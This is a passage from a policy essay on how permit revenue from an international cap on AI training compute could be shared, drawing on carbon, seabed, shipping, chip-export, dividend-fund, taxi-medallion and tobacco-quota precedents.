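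A compute treaty could copy the formula. With 54 permits divided according to the quotas and six reserved for poorer countries, the United States would receive $2.7 billion, China $1.62 billion and the poorer countries an extra $600 million between them. The EU formula is probably the best model available, because it has survived for more than a decade and has moved a lot of money. But EU members share a court, a budget and a single market, and a rich country that gives up permits can expect something in return elsewhere. The United States and China have no such relationship with each other or with the poorer countries.

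Even in Europe, governments have been reluctant to let a central body keep the revenue from carbon permits. In 2021 the European Commission proposed taking 25% of it for the EU budget, and later raised the figure to 30%. The change needs every member state's approval, which it had not received by mid-2025.

### The seabed

The law of the sea goes furthest towards public ownership. The 1982 UN convention declares the minerals of the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. It created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the financial benefits fairly, with particular regard for developing countries.

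Industrialised countries disliked the terms and mostly stayed out. In 1994 negotiators dropped limits on production and a duty to transfer technology, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most of the others then joined, but the United States never has. The Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts and none for commercial mining. Its members agreed in principle more than 40 years ago to share the proceeds, but they are still arguing about how to divide them and what royalty miners should pay.

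In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 US law, and within days a Canadian company applied through its US subsidiary. If the mining goes ahead, a country outside the treaty will have shown that it can license mining of the common heritage on its own. Compute negotiators who left the payment rules for later would run a similar but greater risk, because permits would start to earn money in the first year.

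The same convention also requires payments from coastal states that extract oil or minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles offshore. A state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1% of the value of production in the sixth year, rising by one percentage point a year to 7%. The Authority distributes the money to the convention's members. Developing countries that import the mineral in question are exempt from paying.

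This rule closely resembles the compromise in which states sell the permits but pass on a share of the money. Because the 7% rate applies to the full value of production, it takes more than 7% of the rent. In the invented market, buyers pay $180 million for a unit and its permit. A 7% payment would be $12.6 million per unit, or about an eighth of the permit's price, and would give a common fund $756 million a year in total. No country had paid anything under the rule by 2025, so it has had no real test.

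### The shipping levy

The most recent attempt to collect money for an international fund concerns shipping, which produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. In April 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework. Ships whose fuel missed emissions targets would have had to buy "remedial units" at $100 or $380 a tonne, depending on the size of the miss. The proceeds would have gone into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and regarded the framework as a compromise.

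Governments still had to formally adopt the framework. In October 2025, after the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee, they voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. They have now put it off again. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reported that the IMO's committee finished its latest meeting on 4 December 2026 without holding the special session that would have adopted the rules.

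Instead, governments agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from January 2030. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying division would make the later work on guidelines and verification harder. Dominguez has a point, because an agency that relies on governments to inspect ships can't do much with a majority that excludes the United States.

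The outline also weakens the fund. One option, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let a shipping company that missed its targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying, and it could earn a return on them. A delegate told Carbon Brief that if shipping companies choose the projects and own the equity, small island states will be the last to benefit. In a compute treaty, the equivalent would be letting a developer put $100 million into its own safety laboratory instead of buying a permit. That might produce some useful research, but the developer would own the laboratory and keep most of the rent.

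The EU, China, Brazil and the small island states were among the supporters of the IMO framework, so this was not a case of rich countries refusing to pay poor ones. A powerful minority objected to a mandatory charge and could punish countries that supported it. Tuvalu now says it may go to the International Court of Justice. American opposition would be even more damaging to a compute permit scheme, because nobody could sell permits for American data centres without American consent, whereas the IMO could in theory charge most of the world's ships without it.

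States let international bodies charge for services. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets more than nine-tenths of its income from fees, mostly for international patent applications. A compute agency could probably charge developers for inspections in the same way. Judging by the precedents, large states are much less likely to let it keep the rent. The precedents suggest a share of roughly a tenth, or about $600 million in the invented market.

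### Washington's cut of chip sales to China

The United States has already found a way to make money from a restriction on AI. In 2022 it began limiting exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds. This made export permission valuable, because Chinese companies badly wanted the chips and few could get them lawfully.

In April 2025, the US government banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. According to the Tax Policy Center, the government said in July that it would allow the sales, but it held back the licences until August, when Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and said other industries might see similar deals (Fortune, 2025).

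In December 2025, Trump extended the approach to the more powerful H200, this time at 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since told Congress that Trump asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15% and Trump decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang called the chance to compete in China a big gift and said Nvidia would accept the same charge on its newer Blackwell chips, so the permission was evidently worth more to Nvidia than it cost.

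The 2025 deal rested on the companies' agreement, but the 25% charge rests on a rule and a proclamation. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the rule, issued in January 2026, requires those bound for China to pass through the United States for testing by an independent laboratory. The proclamation, issued the day before, imposes a 25% tariff when they enter the United States. Chips for nearly every domestic use are exempt. Importers can normally reclaim a tariff if they re-export the goods, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that this one is not refundable.

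Lawyers have raised several objections:

- **Import powers.** The tariff relies on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), written for members of Congress, finds it debatable whether this covers chips that enter the country only because the government makes them. The Supreme Court has, however, accepted licence fees under Section 232.
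- **Licence fees.** The export control law forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the government has simply moved the till from the licensing office to customs.
- **Export taxes.** The Constitution bans taxes on exports. Dong thinks this argument is stronger against the 25% charge than the 15% one, since the H20s could go straight from Taiwan to China and never leave an American port.

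The government's defenders can argue that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, but this is a weak argument when so many uses are exempt. They can also argue, more convincingly, that a company could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, though that would take years to matter. The objections still look strong, but courts often defer to presidents on security, and Nvidia has little reason to sue over a deal it welcomed. The Cato Institute thought the 15% deal was probably unconstitutional but unlikely to be challenged soon. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group, says that rival chipmakers, American customers and even states that tax Nvidia's profits could bring a case.

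The policy objection matters more for a compute cap. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the money gives agencies a reason to issue licences that undermine national security. Governments that sold compute permits would face the same temptation, especially under a tight cap.

So far, the charge has probably raised little. Officials had approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell to China, or about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). But in July 2026 an American official said that only a very small quantity had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed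 chips to China in the three months to 25 October. A 25% charge on those sales would be $600 million, or possibly less if customs valued the chips below their sale price.

In mid-November, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval. The charge remains in force, but there is little for it to tax at the moment. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a chip tariff or export fee among the options open to American policymakers.

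The episode is good evidence that a government can collect value created by its own restriction, and that a firm will pay if it otherwise can't sell. Unlike in a permit auction, the price was negotiated privately and was a percentage of sales. In the invented market, 25% of the $180 million price would collect $45 million of the $100 million rent, and the 50% Trump first asked for would collect $90 million. Some of what the US government took may also have been Nvidia's monopoly profit rather than scarcity rent.

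China received none of the revenue and could cut most of it off by refusing the chips. If the proceeds of a compute cap went mainly to Washington, China could likewise undermine the cap by declining to enforce it. The American share would also need a firmer legal basis. A charge for permits to train in the United States would not be an export tax, but Congress holds the power to raise and spend revenue. If a president promised to auction 30 permits and send a tenth of the proceeds abroad, Congress would have to approve both the sale and the payment.

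## Paying out the revenue

The $6 billion rent in the invented market would come to about $0.73 each if it were divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, or about $18 each among 340 million Americans. Paying everyone on Earth $100 would take about $820 billion a year, far more than the $300 billion near the top of the earlier guesses for a real cap.

| Rent in a year | Each person on Earth | Each American | Each of the poorest 800 million |
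|---|---|---|---|
| $6bn | $0.73 | $18 | $7.50 |
| $60bn | $7 | $176 | $75 |
| $300bn | $37 | $882 | $375 |
| $820bn | $100 | $2,412 | $1,025 |

The last column uses the World Bank's rough count of people who live on less than $3 a day.

Equal payments worldwide fit Steiner's theory and are the natural starting point for the argument that everyone shut out of training deserves a share. They also leave officials little discretion over who gets the money. But sending someone $0.73 could easily cost more than $0.73, although a fund could get around this by paying once a decade. About 1.3 billion adults also have no bank or mobile-money account to receive the payment.

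Paying an equal share to everyone in one country fits the claim that the rent belongs to the public that made the rule. It would be cheap to run, because tax offices already send people money. If the United States kept all the revenue from its 30 permits, each American would get about $9 a year. Kenyans would get nothing from those permits, although the permits would be worth much less if Kenya let developers train without them.

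### Alaska's fund

Alaska has paid its residents an equal dividend since 1982. Under a 1976 constitutional amendment, at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into a Permanent Fund, and residents, including children, receive part of the fund's investment earnings. The fund was worth about $64 billion in 2019 and had paid each resident an average of about $1,600 a year, according to *The Alaska Permanent Fund as Loose Precedent for AI Data Center ‘UBI’*. The amount varies a lot; it was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

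The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states. They found no fall in overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A dividend of this size evidently doesn't stop many people from working.

Alaska can afford its dividend because it has a lot of oil and very few people. The fund that pays it held about $88,000 per resident in 2019. A global fund with the same amount per person would need about $720 trillion, or six years of world output.

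A compute fund could still be useful if the cap is temporary. Suppose it saves $6 billion a year for ten years and earns 4% a year after inflation. It would then hold about $72 billion and could pay out $2.9 billion a year indefinitely, even if governments dropped the cap. A permanent payout fits George's view that people born later have an equal right to the rent. If the public body spent the revenue as it came in, people alive now would get $6 billion a year for a decade and later generations would get nothing.

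Saving the revenue is less attractive if AI makes later generations very rich, because it takes money from people who are poor today and gives it to people who won't need it. A compute fund should also avoid buying AI shares, because the treaty's fund would then lose money whenever the cap hurt developers.

### The Sky Trust

Peter Barnes, an American entrepreneur, applied Alaska's idea to pollution in his book *Who Owns the Sky?* (2001). He proposed that the United States cap its carbon emissions and make companies that bring coal, oil and gas to market buy permits. A "Sky Trust" would collect the money and pay every American the same amount. Fuel would cost more, but people who burned less carbon than average, as most poor households do, would get back more than they paid. Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins introduced a similar bill in 2009 that would have returned 75% of the auction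 revenue to residents, but Congress never passed it.

The Sky Trust is the closest existing model for a compute dividend because it combines a cap and an auction with equal payments. One of the best arguments for Barnes's dividend is that it would repay households for higher fuel bills. That argument applies poorly to compute, because most households would lose little directly from a cap on AI training. A compute dividend would have to be justified by people's claim to the rent.

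### Whether voters would share with foreigners

The economist Adrien Fabre and his co-authors have tested public support for a worldwide version of the Sky Trust. They surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries that emit most of the world's carbon, and then another 8,000 in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. The second group read about a global cap on emissions whose permit revenue would give every adult in the world $30 a month. They also read what this would cost people like them, which for a typical American was about $85 a month after receiving the $30.

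About 76% of the Europeans and 54% of the Americans supported the scheme. People sometimes tell pollsters what sounds generous, so Fabre and his co-authors also ran a list experiment. Each person saw a list of policies and reported only how many they supported. Some lists included the global scheme and others didn't, so the difference in the average count shows what share of people privately support it. The experiment found no sign that people had exaggerated their support. The researchers also asked people to sign a petition that would go to their head of government, and majorities still agreed, though support in Europe was somewhat lower.

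Sharing a compute rent would cost voters much less than the carbon scheme. If Americans could keep the whole $60 billion of the middle guess, sharing it with the world would cost each of them about $169 a year, or $14 a month. They would also be giving up money they had never received, which is easier than paying more for petrol. But people answered the survey before anyone had campaigned against the carbon scheme, and the talks on the shipping levy showed that governments are much less generous than these respondents. The results are decent evidence that politicians could support a global dividend without losing office over it, but weak evidence that one would pass.

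### Paying the poorest

Payments to the poorest fit Pogge's theory. They fit Beitz's theory if the money also helps poor countries build decent institutions. The argument about exclusion isn't specific to the poor.

Even a small rent can be useful if it goes to fewer people. In a long-running trial in rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gives people about $0.75 a day. At that rate, $6 billion a year would support about 22 million people, and $60 billion would support about 220 million. The trial gave people in other villages roughly $500 each at once, and a third group the same total in monthly payments over two years. Lump-sum recipients started more businesses than those paid over two years. With $6 billion a year, a compute fund could therefore give 12 million people $500 each and move on to others the next year. This would also suit revenue that might not last.

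The main difficulty is identifying who should receive the money. Income tests miss many poor families and create opportunities for corruption. GiveDirectly avoids some of these problems by choosing poor villages and paying every adult in them, though this also gives money to a few people who don't need it.

### Spending it on safety

The public body could also spend the money on inspectors and safety research, which would benefit people without sending them payments. If the rent is small, this spending doesn't have to be worth much to each person to be better than an equal dividend. For example, $6 billion of extra safety work is better if it is worth more than $0.73 a year to the average person.

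Paying for inspection first is consistent with the governments' claim to recover what they spend on enforcement. That spending would be small even compared with $6 billion. Inspectors should probably get a fixed sum rather than a percentage of the revenue, so that they don't gain when permit prices rise.

Safety research could use more money, but the case for funding it weakens as the sums grow. Developers might cut their own safety budgets once public money arrived, and most of the grants would go to researchers in a few rich countries. A government that had given up its AI industry might reasonably object to its share of the rent paying salaries in San Francisco. At $60 billion a year, it would be hard to find enough good research to fund, and cash payments would look better.

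### The dividend in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, has by far the largest dividend of any proposal for capped compute. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down. Countries later confine AI-run industry to closely monitored special economic zones and let their production of chips and robots grow at most fourfold a year. Companies bid for permits to build chips and robots, which they can then trade. In 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots, plus chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

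This cap covers far more than training, so it would create a much larger rent. A company would also pay once, when it builds a chip, rather than each year it uses one. In the invented market, where a year's permit costs $100 million, a permit for a chip's four-year life would sell for a little under $400 million.

The American government pays most of the permit fees to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend, but accounts of the amounts differ. Astral Codex Ten describes a dividend that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million a year in 2035. These figures are adjusted for falling prices, and the dividend is pegged to compute because most other goods become so cheap. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Benzinga's figures are probably closer to the published scenario, since *Buying Into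 the Singularity*, a podcast with two of the scenario's authors, also describes a dividend that rises from $1 million a year to $10 million by 2040.

The starting payment of $45,000 is roughly consistent with the permit price of $200,000. Paying that amount to about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion, and 80 million robot permits would bring in $16 trillion if every robot needed a new permit that year.

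The later figures depend on very fast economic growth. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and that countries use the permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. In the AI Futures Project's model, world output rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year.

Even with that growth, the 2035 dividend would take up most of the economy's output. Suppose American output is $36 trillion in 2031, grows by 50% in 2032 and then grows by 85% a year. It would reach about $342 trillion in 2035. To fund a million dollars for each adult, permit buyers would have to pay $270 trillion, or 79% of that output, leaving little for wages, chipmakers or the developers themselves. This calculation is rough because it depends on how one adjusts for falling prices, and faster growth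 before 2032 would lower the dividend's share of output. The share would also fall after 2035, because by 2040 output would have grown another 22-fold and the dividend only tenfold.

### What the rest of the world gets

In the scenario, the American government also sends money abroad. Benzinga reports that the payments average $1,200 a year for each of about 4 billion adults, rising to $10,000 by 2035. The payments exclude China's citizens because China is having a similar boom.

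If the two payments began together, an American would get about 38 times as much as a foreigner at first, and 100 times as much in 2035. Although the cap would continue to bind everyone, foreigners' share of the total would fall from 28% to 13%. The payment would still greatly raise incomes in poor countries, where $10,000 a year is more than most people earn.

The authors made the foreign payment smaller because that seemed more plausible, not because they think Americans have a better claim. That is a fair reason in a story about what governments might do, but a poor guide for a government negotiating a treaty. If the treaty fixed the foreign share at 28%, each foreign adult would get about $22,000 in 2035 instead of $10,000.

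### Permits as a tax on capital

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka compare Plan A's permits with other ways of sharing AI wealth. They expect that once AI can do every essential job, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. Inequality will then depend on who receives that income. If the government takes a share τ of it and pays the money out equally, and foreigners own none of the capital, their formula reduces to

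Inequality after tax = (1 − τ)² × inequality before tax

Inequality here means the variance of incomes relative to the average. Suppose one person receives $10 from capital and another receives $190. A 50% tax raises $100, which is split equally, leaving them with $55 and $145. The gap halves, and the variance falls to a quarter of its original value.

They treat the permits as such a tax, so they expect the dividend to rise with income from capital. It may not, because permit revenue depends on how tight the cap is. Raising the cap in the invented market from 60 to 70 units lowers permit revenue, even though suppliers' sales of compute grow from $4.8 billion to $5.95 billion. In Plan A the cap rises every year, so the dividend keeps growing only if demand for chips and robots grows faster than the cap.

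Growiec and his co-authors prefer universal basic capital, which gives each person a share in the capital itself. Permits spread only the proceeds and leave ownership as concentrated as before, and the co-authors expect owners to lobby for a dividend that grows more slowly than their profits. Universal basic capital avoids this only if people cannot sell their shares, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

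They also say that an equal payment has no effect on inequality, leaving aside where the money comes from. That is true of the gap in dollars but not of relative inequality. If two people with $10,000 and $90,000 each receive another $10,000, the richer one goes from having nine times as much as the poorer one to five times as much. A dividend would therefore reduce relative inequality somewhat even if it weren't funded by a tax on the rich.

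The model also implies that if foreigners own most of the capital in a country with little AI of its own, incomes there can become more equal while the country gets poorer. National taxes wouldn't help such a country much, which is a good argument for sharing permit revenue across borders.

### The critics of Plan A

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to both the economics and the politics of Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, reproduces the criticisms and answers them. Krier doubts that output will grow by 50% in 2032, especially if permit revenue has to pay for $1 million a year per American. Krier thinks an AI that can do a task is still a long way from a robot that is reliable, legal to use and built into how a company works. The AI Futures Project replies that Krier doesn't engage with its detailed case for fast growth.

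Krier objects that a small elite would cap compute and create "state-administered scarcity rents", and he calls the plan de facto nationalisation. The reply points out that AI companies would stay private, and a co-author adds in the comments that cap-and-trade is about the most libertarian way to limit anything.

The reply is right about ownership, but the size of the dividend makes Krier's worry more serious than the reply suggests. A government that collected four-fifths of national output in permit fees would have enormous power over its citizens, even if it owned no shares in AI companies. An equal dividend fixed by law would limit that power, since officials couldn't use it to reward their friends. But they could still threaten to cut it, which would be a serious threat in a country where only 8% of people have jobs.

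In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi thinks the economic forecasts are too optimistic but not crazy, and that the plan would survive much slower growth. It seems that the limits on AI would, but the dividend would not. Paying out the middle guess of $60 billion would give each American adult about $220 a year, or 1/200 of the starting dividend in the scenario.

A small dividend would matter less if slow progress in AI also meant that most people kept their jobs. The danger is that AI could take many jobs without making the economy grow very fast, so people would need money that the permits didn't raise. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, judge eleven policies partly by how well they hold up across different scenarios. A permit dividend does badly on that test, so a government that relied on one would also need ordinary unemployment insurance.

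### Plans to share AI companies

Most American proposals in 2026 would give the public a stake in AI companies rather than a share of permit revenue. Saunders notes in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen* that Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all now favour sharing AI wealth but disagree about who should control it.

Senator Sanders's bill goes furthest. According to Fortune (2026), the government would own half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interest. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could send every American $1,000 a year from an expected 5% dividend, which is consistent with 5% of $7 trillion being about $1,030 per person. But the companies would have to pay the same dividend to their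 other shareholders, bringing the total to $700 billion a year, while the industry is spending nearly $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres.

OpenAI's blueprint is vaguer. *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (Cabili, 2026) describes a 13-page document that would give every American a share of the gains from AI. OpenAI presents it as a starting point for debate. Benzinga mentions a report that OpenAI was offering the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company. For every $1 trillion that OpenAI is worth, such a stake would amount to a one-time payment of about $147 per American.

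A share in a company captures much more than scarcity rent, including profits from good research, profits from market power, and an ordinary return on investment. George would have left much of that with the firms. The plans fit better with Vincent's argument that the public supplied much of the data behind AI. Vincent, like Sanders, suggests a share of half.

Shares are a poor substitute for selling permits, though. Suppose a government owns half of every developer in the invented market. If it gives developers the permits free, it gets back half of the $6 billion rent through its shares, and private shareholders keep the other $3 billion. If it auctions the permits, it collects the whole $6 billion and still owns half of any profit the developers make. A government that wants both kinds of income should therefore sell the permits first.

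Shares can also give citizens some control over what companies do. Epoch AI argues that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than shares held by individuals, and that either would give them more control than a cash income would. At the extreme, it imagines giving each citizen some equipment fitted with a kill switch.

A compute treaty could offer a milder version by giving people tiny fractions of the permits themselves, which they could sell or cancel. People who feared AI could then slow it down a little at their own expense. If a tenth of the world's people cancelled theirs, the cap would fall from 60 units to 54 and the permit price would rise to $115 million. Everyone else would get $0.84 for their share instead of $0.73.

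### A dividend for everyone

The Sanders and OpenAI plans would pay only Americans. That is understandable in a bill before Congress, but it leaves out nearly 96% of the people whom a global cap would bind, including the workers abroad who make the chips.

The Windfall Trust studies how to share wealth from AI. *The Missing Institution*, by Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the trust, makes the case for a global dividend system in a future where AI wealth is concentrated and people can no longer rely on work for an income. Yelizarova wants planning to start now. That is sensible even for people who doubt that such a future is close, because setting up a body that could identify and pay billions of people would take years.

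A compute treaty could start building that system with a small rent. If governments passed on 20% of their permit revenue, the common fund in the invented market would receive $1.2 billion a year. Split equally among everyone on Earth, that would be $0.15 each, too little to notice. At the rate paid in the Kenyan trial, the fund would support about 4.4 million people in the poorest districts of several countries, and it could add more districts if the rent grew.

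## Keeping the settlement from being undone

Later governments and firms could undo any of these arrangements. Firms that had been buying permits could lobby to get them for free, and a treasury that had grown used to the revenue could resist a tighter cap. Governments could also get stuck with a bad settlement, as Iceland did with its fishing quotas.

### The transitional gains trap

Many government schemes meant to help an industry seem to leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. Gordon Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) explains that the gains go to whoever is in the industry when the scheme starts. Later entrants have to buy a licence or quota at a price that includes the expected benefits, so they earn only a normal return. But they would lose heavily if the government ended the scheme.

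Suppose a treaty gives a developer a free, permanent right to use one unit of compute a year, worth $100 million a year in the hypothetical market. The developer sells the right for $1 billion, which gives the buyer a 10% return, the same as it could have earned elsewhere. Governments then impose a 50% charge on income from permits. The right now yields $50 million a year, and its price falls to $500 million if investors still want a 10% return. The buyer loses $500 million, while the developer keeps the full $1 billion from the sale.

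Phasing out the right may not solve the problem. In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, Kay (2004) asks who would want to buy an asset that is certain to depreciate. This is a little too pessimistic, since people buy leases and machines at prices that allow for depreciation. The harm comes from announcing the phase-out after people have bought. Kay also describes how Dublin got around the problem by compensating established taxi operators with additional licences, which they could sell to newcomers.

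Buyers may deserve less sympathy than the example suggests, because they can see the risk and pay less. The Cato Institute's *Should taxi medallion owners be compensated* describes a 1990s study of New York's taxi medallions, the transferable licences that yellow cabs need. At 5% interest, the income from leasing out a medallion for ever was worth $240,000, but medallions sold for $100,000. Buyers were paying as if the income had about a 7% chance of stopping each year. A buyer who saw a 10% yearly chance of losing a compute permit would pay about $500 million for it instead of $1 billion. If governments then cancelled the permit and paid $1 billion in compensation, the buyer would make a large profit.

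The argument works well for investors who own many assets, as most shareholders in AI companies do, but it is much harder to apply to a taxi driver who borrowed the full price of a single medallion.

### New York's taxi medallions

New York limited the number of taxis in 1937. According to the city's Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), existing licence holders kept their licences for an annual fee and could transfer them. Medallions sold for about $2,500 after the Second World War, $100,000 in 1985 and as much as $1.2 million in March 2014. By November 2019 the average price was $164,518.

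The city let Uber and similar companies offer nearly the same service without medallions, though it never abolished them. By 2018 it had licensed about 130,000 other cars for hire, compared with fewer than 14,000 medallion taxis. More than 950 medallion owners went bankrupt. One driver, Mohammed Hoque, bought a medallion in 2014 on an income of about $30,000 a year, with a loan that required him to pay $1.7 million.

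New York gave away the first medallions but auctioned new ones from 1996. It made $855 million from sales between 2002 and 2014, and a pamphlet for a 2014 auction was headed "It's Better than the Stock Market", according to iNFOnews' *Panel says 'mission-driven' investors should help cabbies*. Auctioning permanent rights therefore doesn't prevent the trap. The public, rather than a lucky first holder, gets the money, but it still faces buyers who have paid full price.

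Medallion owners' lawsuits failed, according to *Distressed Drivers*, a law journal article that argues for government aid instead. The city eventually helped them through a deal to cut debts that averaged $550,000 to no more than $200,000, as Matthews (2022) reported in *New York City announces debt relief plan for struggling taxi drivers*. The city paid lenders $30,000 per medallion and guaranteed the rest of the loan. By early 2025, the programme had provided $471 million in debt relief to 2,034 owners, none with more than six medallions, according to the taxi commissioner's testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Overview and impact of the Taxi Medallion Owner Relief Program* (2025). City grants totalled $65.7 million, with another $50 million in a reserve fund, so lenders seem to have borne most of the cost.

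New York Focus' *‘I Don’t See No Future’* (2024) reported that hundreds of drivers were still stuck with their debts because their lenders had refused the relief deal. The city also took on a risk by guaranteeing restructured loans, because owners who owe more than their medallion is worth have a good reason to stop paying. *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (2025), in the trade newsletter AutoMarketplace, put a medallion's value at about $115,000 in October 2025, while a restructured loan started at $170,000 after the city's payment. When the commissioner testified, payments on 419 medallions with city guarantees were at least 90 days late.

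A fairer rescue might have started with people who bought their medallions from the city. Matthew Daus, a lawyer quoted in Windels Marx's *NYC Medallion Bailout Plan* (2020), wanted the rescue to focus partly on buyers at the city's 2013 and 2014 auctions.

New York's taxi medallions have lost about nine-tenths of their value, but the privilege they confer still has defenders. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reported in June that the taxi lobby, unions and the mayor were keeping Waymo's driverless taxis out of New York, though they ran in ten other American cities. Drivers get little from the privilege. They take home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax, and some are still paying off medallion loans (Khalifeh, 2026, *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*).

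### The tobacco buyout

From 1938, the United States limited tobacco growing with quotas on how much each farm could sell. The quotas kept prices high, so buyers turned to cheaper foreign tobacco, and officials responded by cutting the quotas. By 2004, most quota owners no longer grew tobacco.

Congress ended the system that year and paid the owners. They got $7 for each pound of quota, in ten annual instalments, and active growers got $3 a pound (Womach 2005, *Tobacco Quota Buyout*). The total was about $9.6 billion.

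| | Number | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Quota owners | about 416,000 | $6.7bn |
| of whom landlords who did not grow tobacco | about 359,000 | part of the $6.7bn |
| Active growers, nearly all of them also owners | about 57,000 | $2.9bn |

Cigarette makers and importers funded the payments through a levy of about five cents a packet. They could also expect cheaper leaf. Womach reports forecasts that American prices would fall by 20–30%, and Capehart (2005), in *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End*, suggests 30–40%.

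The buyout ended the quotas, whereas New York has never managed to end its medallions. But someone who had inherited quota that a grandfather got free in 1938 received the same $7 a pound as someone who had bought it. A similar buyout of 60 permanent compute permits at $1 billion each would cost $60 billion, so the public would have to give up ten years of rent to recover what it had given away.

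Public health campaigners and the cigarette company Philip Morris had supported the buyout as part of a bargain that would also let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. The Senate passed both parts, but the final law contained only the buyout, and the agency did not get its authority over tobacco until 2009. Governments that pay permit holders to accept a tighter cap should put the payment and the cap in the same law.

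### Permits that expire

The simplest safeguard is to make permits short-lived, so that nobody has much to lose when the rules change. The table shows what a buyer would pay for different rights, assuming a 10% discount rate and income of $100 million at the end of each year.

| Right to one unit of compute a year | Sale price | Buyer's loss from a surprise 50% charge |
|---|---|---|
| For one year | $91m | $45m |
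| For four years, shrinking by a quarter-unit each year | $208m | $104m |
| For ten years | $614m | $307m |
| For twenty years | $851m | $426m |
| Permanent | $1,000m | $500m |

A twenty-year permit is worth 85% as much as a permanent one, so a long fixed term gives little protection. One-year permits give the most, but they make planning difficult. A developer that signs a ten-year lease on a data centre can't know what permits will cost in the third year, or whether it will win any. Governments could help by selling some permits early. If they sold 15 of each year's 60 permits three years in advance, developers could secure part of what they needed, and governments could still tighten the cap to 15 units without buying any permits back.

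The second row of the table is a published schedule for ending free permits. This reduces investors' certainty less than any other safeguard, because they know from the start how many free permits they will get and when those will end. It works only if politicians keep to it, and the European Commission's proposal to give some industries until 2038 suggests they may not. A developer with 10 free permits would gain about $750 million if governments froze the schedule for a year after the first cut, so it would have a strong incentive to argue that the year was exceptional.

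### Permits that are not property

The American programme that cut acid rain gave power stations free allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, which companies could trade or save for later years. But in the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, Congress wrote that an allowance "does not constitute a property right" and kept the power to end or limit it. The market later collapsed after court decisions and new regulations. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins drew the lesson that the government can take away what it has given.

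Wording like this gives governments strong protection in American courts. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but a court first has to find that there was property to take. The Federal Circuit explained in *Members of the Peanut Quota Holders Association, Inc. v. United States* (2005) that a statute can prevent a permit from becoming protected property by saying so. Without such wording, a tradable compute permit under a fixed cap might well count as property, because courts look at whether holders can sell the right and keep others from sharing it.

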